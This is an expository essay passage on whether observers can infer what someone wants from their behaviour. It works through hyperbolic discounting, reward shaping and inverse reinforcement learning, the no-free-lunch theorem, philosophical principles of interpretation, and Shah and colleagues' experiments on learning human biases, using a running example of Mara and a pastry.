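Theories of human planning are usually more specific than a limit on mistakes. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t. It led to the abandoned gym membership, and it could also explain Mara's evening. Suppose a pastry is worth 6 to her, and skipping it brings a health benefit worth 10 three steps later.

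| Steps before the pastry | Value of the pastry | Value of health |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 2.50 |

At the kitchen table, five steps before Mara can buy the pastry, the discounted value of health is slightly higher than that of the pastry. When the pastry is at hand, its value is 6 and that of health is 2.5. Mara therefore plans to avoid the bakery but then buys the pastry, although her reward function never changes.

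A patient planner fits Mara's choices equally well. Suppose she doesn't discount at all and health is always worth 10 to her, but a pastry is worth 6 until she sees it and 12 afterwards. She again chooses health in the morning and pastry in the evening. On the hyperbolic account, she gives up 10 to get 6, so a friend who led her home by another street would be helping her. On the patient account, a friend who pulled her away from the counter would leave her with 10 instead of 12.

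The two accounts differ about the steps in between. The hyperbolic Mara changes her mind three steps before the pastry, and the patient Mara changes hers when she sees it. If she can't see it from three steps away, asking her at every step would show which account is wrong. But a defender of the patient account could make it fit perfectly again by saying that the pastry's value rises three steps away. This kind of repair is always available, as it was with the chocolate bidder.

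The friends can rule out the repair by assuming that a pastry is worth the same to Mara wherever she is. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning uses exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ. The pastry then has the higher discounted value whenever 6 is more than 10γ³. The distance to the bakery cancels out, so this is true either all day or not at all. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that only exponential discounting has this consistency. If the pastry's value is constant and Mara's planner is some form of discounting, her change of mind shows that the discounting isn't exponential. The friends can learn this about her planner only because they first assumed something about her reward function.

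### What a known planner leaves open

Observers who know the planner usually still can't recover the whole reward function. For an agent close to the noisily rational one, Cao and colleagues found that one number per state remains free. These free numbers correspond to *reward shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace the reward function R with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

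where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that might come next. This adds Φ(s) to the long-run value of every action in state s. The gaps between actions stay the same, and so does the agent's behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left for such an agent when observers know the environment and γ.

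Suppose Mara gets 6 from buying a pastry and 0 from everything else, and γ is 0.9. Setting Φ to −6 inside the bakery and 0 elsewhere produces a second reward function, in which buying is worth 0, leaving the bakery empty-handed is worth −6, and turning towards the bakery is worth 5.4. Under this function, Mara likes heading for the bakery and hates leaving with nothing, but the pastry itself gives her no reward. Both functions predict the same behaviour as long as the street leads to the bakery. If roadworks divert the street somewhere else, only the second function still gives Mara a reason to take it.

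Econometricians usually remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, often at zero. In each state, the odds of choosing one action over another give the difference between their long-run values. An anchor with zero reward gets all its long-run value from the states that follow it. This gives one equation per state, and the equations have a single joint solution. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. But it does affect predictions about new environments. If leaving the bakery empty-handed is the anchor, the observer infers that Mara likes pastry. If buying is the anchor, the observer infers that she likes heading to the bakery, and will mispredict her response to the roadworks if she really likes pastry.

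Some machine-learning methods try to learn from the data how much of the apparent reward is shaping. Kang finds that one of them, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, recovers only the probabilities of the agent's actions on its own. To separate reward from shaping, it needs four further conditions to all hold: rewards depend only on the state, actions have predictable results, the observed transitions connect the states well enough, and training reaches an exact solution.

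Watching people in different company can help an observer infer their rewards, just as watching them on different streets can. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) consider agents who care about their own rewards and, to some degree, about each other's. Watching one group reveals each agent's own rewards only up to shaping, even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is. Watching each agent in two groups that behave differently enough reveals those rewards up to an added constant, even if the observer doesn't know how altruistic the agents are. Mara's friends might learn more by comparing her walks with a dieter to her walks with a bread lover. However, the proofs assume that everyone is noisily rational and knows what the others want.

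The planner also includes the agent's beliefs, which behaviour may not reveal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for agents that choose optimally and have a known goal. In one example, a medical AI system has learned exactly what each of two treatments does for its patients. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but they imply different treatments for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The observer therefore can't predict which treatment the system will choose for those patients.

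### Discount factors, known and unknown

The results on shaping take γ as given. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal it, because the anchor argument works for any γ between 0 and 1, and an observer who picks the wrong one still finds a reward function that fits perfectly. Suppose the observer infers from Mara's odds of buying that buying is worth 1 more to her in the long run than walking on, and already knows that walking on brings a benefit of 10 the next day. The pastry must then be worth 1 + 10γ, which is 1 if Mara ignores the future (γ = 0), 6 if γ is 0.5, and 10 if γ is 0.9.

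Magnac and Thesmar's paper is a standard reference for this problem and for its usual remedy, an *exclusion restriction*, which assumes that some change affects what an action leads to but not how rewarding the action is at the time. Suppose the next-day benefit doubled to 20. The long-run advantage of buying would fall from 1 to −4 if γ were 0.5, and to −8 if γ were 0.9, so the observer could work out γ from Mara's new odds of buying. But the observer has to be sure that whatever doubled the benefit did not also change how much she enjoys pastry.

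Observers who know the reward can infer the planner's unknown parameter instead. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, recovered the memory limits of simulated agents from fewer than 100 steps of behaviour, but they specified in advance the agents' task and the general way the agents forget.

If an agent discounts hyperbolically, an observer may be unable to help the agent even if the observer knows exactly how it discounts. With exponential discounting, shaping does not change which policy is best in the environment the observer watched. Skalse and Abate proved that with non-exponential discounting, information about the reward function from behaviour is generally not enough to identify the best policy.

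An adapted version of their gym example shows how this happens. Suppose the agent makes a new plan at every step and expects to follow it. In the original version, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth 1 at the start, but exercising is worth −1 once the agent has the membership, so it buys the membership and then goes home.

A second agent values buying at 1, exercising at −1 and the benefits at nothing. Its best initial plan is to buy and go home, which is again worth 1, and exercising afterwards is again worth −1. The two agents value their options identically at both decisions, so even noisy versions of them would act with the same probabilities. Yet without discounting, the first would gain −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 by buying and exercising, while the second would do best to buy and go home. A friend watching them couldn't tell which one to encourage to exercise.

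Some uncertainty about the planner also remains when an observer knows that an agent discounts hyperbolically. In the original example, the agent could stick to its first plan and exercise, plan afresh and go home, or foresee that it would go home and never buy the membership. Skalse and Abate point out that the usual definition of the best policy no longer works when preferences change over time, and they define three planners for such agents.

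### Letting choices reveal mistakes

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in the late 2000s that choices can reveal mistakes as well as wants if the observer has a theory of how people go wrong and makes modest assumptions about what they want. Suppose a gambler sees a fair coin land heads several times and then accepts poor odds to bet on tails. If we assume she values money equally whichever side comes up, her bet shows that she mistakenly thinks tails is more likely. Without that assumption, she may instead value money more when the coin lands tails.

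*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) studies people who choose the best of the options they notice but don't notice everything. It assumes that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. Suppose Mara picks a bun when the bakery has buns, croissants and tarts, but picks a croissant when the tarts have sold out. Since removing the tarts changed her choice, she must have noticed them. She picked the bun anyway, so she prefers buns to tarts.

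Under this assumption, an observer can infer a preference only when removing an option changes the choice. If Mara's choices were perfectly consistent, they would reveal nothing about her preferences, because she might have noticed only the item she picked each time. Someone who notices only one option chooses it whatever she wants, so the class of planners again includes some that ignore the reward function.

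Applied work mostly keeps the simpler assumption that people maximise their expected reward, apart from random shocks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and machine-learning versions of this approach and note that both still face the problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences.

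### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

A human observer's idea of how Mara plans is unlikely to be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how fast the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the assumed planner. They measured the difference between the assumed and real planners by KL divergence, which is zero when both give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart.

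The first result is discouraging and applies to agents that choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observations and any allowed divergence, however small, there is a possible true planner within that divergence of the assumed one that would make the squared error in the observer's inferred reward more than half the largest possible.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single parameter determines whether it wants low numbers or high ones. The observer assumes noisy rationality, sees the agent pick 1 and infers that it wants high numbers. In fact it wants low numbers but hugely overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the agent rarely picks a number from it, so its actual planner is almost the same as the one the observer assumes. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because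 the bias has to fall exactly on the actions the observer happened to see.

Their second result is a bound on the average error, taken over the sets of observations the agent might produce:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the planners

The divergence on the right is an average over the states that the agent visits, given its true reward. Halving it halves the bound.

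The bound depends on two conditions. The first is that an observer who knew the planner could identify the true reward from the observations, which rules out the ambiguity from shaping. The second, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as the constant c. Once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it then can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding.

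The log-concavity condition can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent move up has two separate ranges to choose from, and a small error about the planner could change which one the observer infers.

With unlimited data, the observer picks the reward under which the assumed planner best explains the data. The true reward explains them less well, but the shortfall is at most the divergence between the planners. Since the fit worsens at a guaranteed rate as the reward moves away from the observer's choice, this bounds how far away the true reward can be. Hong and colleagues assume both planners are log-concave, but this argument requires that only of the assumed one.

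The constant c matters as much as the divergence. Suppose an observer assumes that Mara is noisily rational with β = 1, when she also has a slight weakness for smells. If buying and walking on are worth the same to her, the weakness might lead her to buy on 55 evenings in 100 instead of 50, and the observer would infer that buying is worth 0.2 more. If buying is really worth 4.6 more to her, she would buy on 99 evenings in 100 without the weakness and 99.5 with it. The observer would then infer a gap of 5.3, which is wrong by 0.7. The divergence falls from 0.005 to 0.0015 between the two cases, but the error more than triples. The curve bends at a rate of 0.25 when the odds are even and only about 0.01 when Mara buys 99 times in 100. Near-certain choices are weak evidence of how strong a want is, so a small error about the planner can greatly distort the estimate.

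Hong and colleagues also derived bounds for particular biases. If the observer is wrong about how impatient the agent is, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, γ. But this bound can be very weak. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed γ of 0.9 and a true γ of 0.8, it limits the divergence only to 20, which is thousands of times the divergence in either of Mara's examples. The bound shows that the resulting error disappears as the observer's estimate of γ improves, but not that a reasonably good estimate makes the error acceptably small.

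Their experiments are more encouraging. In simulated grids, agents underestimated how often their moves would go astray or gave too little weight to the future, and small divergences led to small errors about what the goal was worth. The team also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and fitted a single policy to their play. Many players didn't allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-optimal play misjudged where the landing pad was. As the team blended more of the human policy into the assumed one, the error fell steadily, and no small divergence produced a large error.

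The team had the players' real behaviour to copy, so the blended model improved by moving directly towards it. But a friend who revises her view of how Mara plans could easily move in the wrong direction. Skalse and Abate also cite work showing that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic for the inference. For example, someone who doesn't know the greengrocer was shut may read too much into Mara's choice of a pastry.

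The bound offers some reassurance to an observer whose planner is nearly the same as Mara's, but only for a limited kind of question. Each experiment inferred a single number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. The log-concavity condition has to hold in every state, so the agent's action in each state must carry information about everything the observer wants to infer. That is plausible for one number, but not for a reward function with a separate number for every state and action. Mara's friends would first have to narrow the question to something like how much she wants pastry compared with health, and assume that the answer stays the same all day. That assumption already excludes the possibility that her wants change at the corner.

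The average divergence can also hide the difference that matters most. Suppose a friend plans exactly as Mara does except when the air smells of bread. If Mara smells bread on one evening in forty, their planners are very close on average, but they differ in the situation the friend is trying to interpret.

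## The argument that people built alike share the missing assumption

Mara's friends have an advantage over the observers in the theorem, because they plan their own evenings with the same kind of brain that Mara uses to plan hers. People who hear about the theorem often feel that this answers it. Their argument goes like this:

1. People turn wants into actions by nearly the same mental machinery (*shared architecture*).
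2. What an observer expects of other people reflects her own machinery.
3. She therefore treats only a few planners as possible, and those few are close to the ones people really have.
4. She therefore can't pair any reward function she likes with any behaviour, and can learn what people want by watching them.

If the argument works, it explains both why Mara's friends agree and why they might be right.

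### Same machinery, different settings

Two people can be built alike and still have different planners. Suppose everyone discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where k measures impatience. Mara's k is 1 and, as before, she values a pastry at 6 and the later health benefit at 10. Her friend Ines has a k of 0.2.

Ines assumes that Mara is as patient as she is. When Mara buys the pastry, Ines infers that it is worth more to Mara than 10/1.6, or 6.25. Five steps earlier, at the kitchen table, Mara planned to avoid it, so Ines infers that it is worth less than about 7.7. This range excludes the true value, 6. With the right k, Ines would have put the value between 2.5 and about 6.7.

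Ines still correctly concludes that Mara valued health more that evening and gave in to what was close at hand. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have had to conclude that Mara's wants had changed. How similar two people need to be therefore depends on what one is trying to infer about the other. Ines can recognise a lapse because she assumes the right kind of planner, but she can't say exactly how much Mara likes pastry.

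People can also have the machinery without having the right expectations about it, just as they can digest food without knowing how digestion works. Armstrong and Mindermann note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, which counts against the idea that everyone has a good intuitive grasp of them. They also cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases.

Ines may not need to understand her planner if she can run it. She imagines wanting to eat well, imagines the smell at the corner, and notices that she would probably go in. She learns from this that buying a pastry is compatible with wanting to eat well, even if she has never heard of hyperbolic discounting. Researchers disagree about how much people rely on this method. But the method has to start from a want, so Ines needs to know which of her own mental states are wants. She can't work this out from her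 behaviour, because the theorem applies to her policy as much as to Mara's. She can look inward, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

### What a look inside would add

If Ines can rely on shared architecture, she knows something about Mara that isn't in Mara's policy. An appendix to the no-free-lunch paper gives an example of why this could matter. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her full house loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and calls so that he can enjoy a big win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

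Someone who could read the program behind Alice's decision might be able to tell whether she wants the money or Bob. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half suggests that she wants the money. One that estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half suggests that she wants Bob.

This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program stand for. A variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else, and nobody has labelled the parts of Alice's brain. Ines could assume that Mara's mental states stand for the same things as her own. She would then learn more than she could from watching Mara's behaviour alone, but only if their minds are alike and Ines has interpreted her own correctly.

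The argument's last step is also too strong, because even a known planner can produce the same behaviour from different wants. Shared architecture can narrow down what Mara might want, but how much depends on the planner.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann say about people

Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate this argument in the no-free-lunch paper. They write that their result applies to humans as well as machines, so they think people must share priors that they did not learn from observation. They call these priors *normative assumptions* because they include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The paper doesn't explain where these priors come from. Shared architecture is one explanation, and it doesn't refute the theorem.

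But the priors need not be innate, since a common upbringing could make Mara's friends agree just as a common biology could. Ines might have learned about temptation from her grandmother, by hearing which purchases the family called signs of weakness. She would then have learned her assumption by observing other people's verdicts. The theorem implies only that nobody could have reached those verdicts from behaviour alone.

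Armstrong later proposed a biological explanation. He suggested that people have an empathy module, E, which estimates what someone wants from that person's behaviour, and a prediction module, P, which uses the estimate to forecast what the person will do next. Because evolution is "colossally lazy", he argued, these modules differ little from one person to another. If h is the history of Mara's behaviour and h* is her own inside view of it, then

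E(Ines, h) ≈ E(another friend, h) ≈ E(Mara, h*)

The first approximate equality explains why Mara's friends agree with each other, and the second explains why she often agrees with them. According to Armstrong, her friends predict her successfully because E and P evolved together.

He concluded that the theorem and the everyday objection to it are both correct. Without assumptions, nobody can get from behaviour to wants, but people who have these modules can. For people predicting other people, he thought the objection was the more useful of the two, and recommended trusting one's gut. He gave three limits:

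- The modules work well only in typical situations. They would start to fail if people could modify themselves at will, or if they had to interpret very strange beings. Armstrong counts even people in seventh-century China as typical compared with the full range of possible minds.
- Someone who wants a machine to make the same judgements has to supply the modules, and nobody knows how to write them down. Tasks that are easy for people are often hard to program.
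- The modules are similar but not identical, and they vary between people and between cultures.

The second limit can be hard to notice. Armstrong describes programmers who build a detector for clickbait, meaning articles that people click on but wouldn't want to read. The programmers collect examples, train the detector and adjust it until the results look right. They may think of this as debugging, but they are using their own empathy modules to choose the examples and judge the results. The detector depends on assumptions that nobody wrote down, and may do badly on articles unlike the ones the programmers considered.

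Armstrong offers the modules as an interpretation, without direct evidence that they exist or vary little. His approximate equalities also describe only agreement, so they would hold even if everyone's module made the same mistake.

### A mind in which the reasonable explanation is short

The argument also has a mathematical version, which relies on how the length of a description depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the length needed to describe one language in the other. This constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two languages.

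The paper concedes that its claim about simplicity is false in some languages, such as one designed so that the program for the reasonable pair is just "0" and the programs for all other pairs are extremely long. An observer who thought in that language and preferred short descriptions, as humans perhaps do, would find the reasonable pair immediately.

Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages with a definition. They call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own reverse, adds at most c bits to its description. In the contrived language, converting the reasonable pair adds a huge number of bits, so the language is c-reasonable only for a huge c. They rely on intuition for how small c should be, and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

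A brain can favour the reasonable pair without being so contrived. In the earlier illustration, each degenerate pair took at most 1,000,100 bits. Suppose the reasonable pair takes 1,050,000 bits in the same language, with 900,000 for planning machinery that everyone shares and 150,000 for what is particular to Mara. A simplicity prior then strongly favours the degenerate pairs.

Now suppose Ines's brain has the shared machinery built in and can refer to it in 10 bits. For her, the reasonable pair takes 150,010 bits. The degenerate pairs also become much shorter, because she can describe Mara's policy as whatever the reasonable pair produces. If this takes 100 extra bits, and turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes another 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 150,210 bits. Unless Ines has an even shorter way to describe the policy, the reasonable pair now comes first and the degenerate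 pairs just after it. Kokotajlo proposed this order, and for Ines it results from having the planner built in.

The built-in planner also helps Ines infer the sign of the reward function. If that planner works toward what its owner wants, she needs a few more bits to describe one that does the opposite.

However, the built-in machinery is itself an assumption about Mara. The 900,000 bits have moved from the description of Mara to the observer's brain. Another observer might have a perfectly rational planner built in. For that observer, the changing-wants reading could be short and the bad-planning reading long, and both would fit Mara's policy. Watching Mara could not show either observer whose brain was better suited to understanding her. Ines got her assumption from evolution or upbringing, not from Mara's behaviour, so she may never notice that she is making one.

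### Charity and humanity

Philosophers of language had already debated what an interpreter must assume about another person. Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. What speakers say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, so the interpreter must infer both from the same evidence, much like an observer who knows neither the planner nor the reward function. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely rational and mostly right about the world, as judged by the interpreter's own standards. He thought this assumption was unavoidable, because if a creature's beliefs seemed mostly false and incoherent, the interpreter would have no reason to think it had beliefs at all.

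Charity would apply equally to a visitor from another planet, since it doesn't require the speaker to be built like the interpreter. But it can go wrong when people make ordinary mistakes. Suppose Mara tries the greengrocer's door on a public holiday, thinking the shop is open. An interpreter who made her beliefs true wherever possible would conclude that she knew it was shut and wanted to rattle the handle. Davidson's own version was less extreme, since he allowed for mistakes that an interpreter could explain.

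Richard Grandy made such mistakes central in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under his *principle of humanity*, an interpreter chooses the reading on which the other person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are connected as much like the interpreter's own as possible. An interpreter following this principle would conclude that Mara forgot about the holiday, because the interpreter might have forgotten it too. Grandy's reason was that we predict other people partly by considering what we would do if we had their beliefs and desires.

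The two principles can support different readings of Mara's evening. Charity, if it covers planning, favours the changing-wants reading because it makes her rational all day. Humanity favours the bad-planning reading if the interpreter also tends to break resolutions at the smell of bread. But an interpreter who has never broken a resolution might apply the same principle and conclude that Mara's wants had changed. Interpreters who use humanity can recognise common mistakes that charity would explain away, but the reading they reach depends on what they are like themselves.

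In "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and language. The theorem's observer knows less, since Lewis's facts include what happens in Karl's brain. Lewis proposed several principles that a solution should satisfy together. Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does, and they should be largely the ones he ought to have. Lewis admitted that "ought" here reflects our own opinion, and that it might mean what we would have believed and desired in Karl's place. His version of charity is therefore close to Grandy's principle of humanity.

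Under another of Lewis's principles, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. According to the philosopher Adrian Piper's chapter *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, Lewis thought there should probably be a similar principle for desires but had difficulty stating it. An interpreter of Mara needs such a principle to decide how much weight to give her morning plans, her evening purchase and what she says about either.

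Lewis also held that if two solutions satisfied all the principles perfectly, this would show only that we had not yet found them all. He could therefore have accepted the theorem as showing that rules about behaviour and simplicity are not enough. He regarded the remaining principles as part of common sense. Piper's book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Lewis's view that our general theory of persons makes an empirical claim about human beings, one "so well confirmed that we take it quite for granted".

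The theorem makes it hard to see what could have confirmed the assumption that people's actions serve their desires. To check it, we need to know their desires, and we usually find these out by making the same assumption. Piper raises a related objection in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*. She argues that the principle of charity turns the facts about Karl into an account of our own behaviour, while the principle that his desires must make sense of his actions lets us add desires that nobody can observe. We then learn little about Karl from the physical facts beyond what we have assumed.

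### Harsanyi's common function

Economists reached the assumption of similarity through a different question, whether one person wants something more than another does. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. The answer depends on *utility*, a measure of how much satisfaction each person gets. One friend's choices may show that she prefers the concert to an evening at home, but not whether she would gain more from it than another friend would.

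Harsanyi's solution is to suppose that the same psychological laws govern everyone. If A is a person's situation and z lists the personal characteristics that make her differ from others, such as the effects of her genes, education and experience, then her utility is

U = V(A, z)

The function V is the same for everyone, and only A and z vary. If Ines knew V and Mara's characteristics, she could work out how much Mara would enjoy the concert, even if Ines herself hated Mozart.

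*Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) discusses the assumption behind this, which Harsanyi called the *similarity postulate*. Under this postulate, once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on, we may assume that other people's basic psychological reactions are much like our own. Harsanyi accepted that nobody could test this by direct observation, because nobody has direct access to another person's feelings.

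The claim that everyone shares V is empty unless z is limited in some way. If Mara's z could contain a complete table of how much she enjoys everything, V would only have to look up the answer, and any group of creatures, however different, would share it. This resembles the planner that outputs Mara's policy whatever she wants, since in both cases one component contains all the information. The postulate is informative only if z is fairly short and others can find out what is in it.

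Harsanyi thought that people have to rely on their own very imperfect estimates of V and will sometimes make significant errors, especially about people from very different cultural and social backgrounds. In one of his examples, a group of people claim to get great enjoyment from an esoteric form of abstract art that he can't enjoy despite his best efforts. He may have no way of telling whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He considered such cases rare in practice and thought philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and misfortunes.

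Harsanyi had earlier suggested that observers could make up for not knowing V by imagining themselves in the other person's position, with that person's attitudes. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* objects that Ines can't fully imagine being Mara if some characteristic affects Mara's welfare and Ines couldn't acquire it without becoming a different person.

### From one species to one psychology

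Harsanyi postulated that people are similar, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a cause. In *Simulation and interpersonal utility*, Goldman (1995) argued that ordinary people compare utilities by simulation and that this method is reliable. It can be reliable only if people are alike, and Goldman suggested that natural selection had made them "hyper-similar". Unlike Davidson's charity, this is an empirical hypothesis and could be false. Goldman thought firm evidence for it would be hard, though possible, to find. Rossi (2014), in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, examined the case for reliability and concluded more cautiously that the problem of comparing utilities may have a scientifically acceptable solution under certain conditions.

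Goldman credited the idea of hyper-similarity to another philosopher, Roy Sorensen, who described how empathy could reinforce itself. People who use themselves as a model of others do best if they resemble the people around them. Average people understand more of their neighbours, prosper and have more children, which makes the next generation more alike and empathy more useful.

Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, sets out the evolutionary case in more detail before criticising it. The argument from selection is that how people evaluate things affects what they choose, and therefore whether they survive and have children. If one way of evaluating works best, selection should push everyone towards it, much as it has given people livers that work in broadly the same way. The argument from common ancestry is that humans interbreed and differ genetically by only about 0.1%, so long-established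 traits should work similarly in everyone, even without strong selection.

Schulz's first objection is that broad similarity can leave large differences. Most leaves on a sugar maple are about 4.5 inches across, but some are 3 and others are 6. The second is that there may be more than one good way to evaluate things, so different populations can settle on different ones. Even physical traits can vary like this, as with haemoglobin production in Tibetan highlanders.

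His third objection is that much of human thinking evolved in response to culture. We may have inherited a system for acquiring preferences from the people around us, rather than a universal set of preferences. Schulz argues that this could extend to how intensely we want things. Stoic and Buddhist teachers tell people to restrain their feelings, whereas the biblical Jacob tears his clothes in grief and refuses to be comforted. People who grow up with different stories may learn different baselines and units for their wants, and so may not share one psychology even though they belong to the same species.

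Schulz then uses culture to repair part of the argument. He assumes that the intensity of people's wants, which he calls their utility scale, makes no difference to their behaviour, so selection can't favour one scale directly. But a scale can spread if the same myth teaches it alongside something useful. In his computer model, ten families settle an area, each with a random farming practice and a random utility scale, both numbered out of 100. The family with the best farming practice supplies the society's founding myth, which includes its utility scale. Families with better farming practices are more likely to reproduce. Children start with their parents' scale, plus a small random change, and then move towards the one in the myth:

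new scale = old scale + d(1 − b) × (myth's scale − old scale)

Here b measures how attached people are to what they inherited, and d measures how closely learning the scale is tied to learning the farming practice. If b is 0.5 and d is 1, each generation closes half of its distance from the myth. If d is 0.1, it closes only a twentieth, but even that keeps people close together. If the random changes have a standard deviation of 1, as in Schulz's model, and we ignore differences in family size, the spread of scales settles at a standard deviation of about 0.6 when d is 1 and about 3 when d is 0.1.

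In one of Schulz's runs, the whole society ended up with scales between 70 and 80, and in another, between 25 and 35. He concludes that comparisons of utility may sometimes be possible within a culture and will be harder between cultures, though studying a culture's art and myths could help outsiders translate.

The model assumes much of this result, because its formula moves people towards a common myth. Schulz describes the model as simple and idealised. It also assumes that stories teach people how strongly to want things. Schulz acknowledges that stories might teach only how strongly to express wants. If scales really have no effect on behaviour, it would be very hard to tell whether people had learned to want things more strongly or only to express their wants more strongly. The model does show that people could come to share a psychological trait that is neither inherited nor useful.

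Schulz's conclusions are about comparing people, and he notes that mind-reading may not require such comparisons. Ines can ask whether Mara wants pastry more than health without knowing whether Mara wants either of them more than Ines does. Doubling all of Mara's rewards would not change the answer to the first question.

His objections to the evolutionary argument still matter for Mara's planner. If culture affects how people make decisions, then Ines can't infer from their common biology alone that Mara plans as she does. Selection would not necessarily favour one split between wants and planning either, because two planner-reward pairs that produce the same behaviour give their owners the same chance of surviving. Common ancestry is a better reason than selection to expect Ines and Mara to have the same machinery. For the parts that people learn, Ines would also need to have learned from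 the same sort of people as Mara did.

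## Whether observers can use themselves as the model

Ines may have the same planning machinery as Mara without knowing how it works, but she could find out by studying herself. She sees only Mara's actions, whereas in her own case she also seems to know what she wants. Her own choices therefore give her what machine-learning researchers call *labelled* examples, in which each action is paired with a reward. Ines could learn from them how a person turns wants into actions, and then use that knowledge to work out what Mara wants.

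Suppose Ines knows that a slice of cake is worth 7 to her, and that skipping it brings a health benefit worth 10 three steps later. She notices that she means to skip the cake until she is two steps away from it, and then changes her mind. If she discounts hyperbolically, the two options must have the same value at that point:

7/(1 + 2k) = 10/(1 + 5k)

The only solution is k = 0.2, so she can work out how impatient she is from a single change of mind. Without the label, she could learn much less from it, because many other combinations of k and cake value, such as a k of 1 and a cake worth 5, would make her change her mind at the same moment.

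This method works for Mara only if Ines is right about what she herself wants and Mara plans the way Ines does. The second condition repeats the assumption of a shared architecture, which already fails in one respect because Mara's k is 1.

### A machine that knows some of the wants

Programmers can't write an exact human planner into a machine by hand because nobody knows exactly how human planning is flawed, as Filan (2020) remarked when introducing an interview with Rohin Shah. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the planner instead.

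They accepted the no-free-lunch theorem and looked for modest assumptions that would get around it. They first assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. This still allows the reversed pair, so they added one of two further assumptions. Either the network is given what the agent wants in some of the tasks, just as Ines knows what she herself wants in some tasks, or the agent is close to optimal.

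The simulated agents moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal. Two discounted hyperbolically, but only one of them foresaw its own temptations. Another saw only nearby rewards. Of the last two, one was overconfident that its moves would go as intended and the other was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version.

When rewards were known for some policies, Shah and colleagues trained the network to model the planner on 7,000 of these, then searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 policies. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted its planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies. They scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

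| How the network got its planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learning from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Starting near-optimal, then learning planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Imitating a noisily rational agent | 79.7% |
| Imitating an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Learning planner and rewards together from a random start | 2.6% |

Labels helped most with some of the agents that resemble Mara. For the noisy hyperbolic discounter that didn't foresee temptation, the network scored 98.5% with labels and 77.3% when it assumed noisy rationality. But on average, using 7,000 labelled examples scored only three points higher than assuming the agent was roughly competent.

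The last row illustrates the theorem. The network that started without a model of how agents plan inferred nearly worthless rewards, yet it predicted better than the other methods what the agents would do when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. It correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, while no other method predicted more than 64%.

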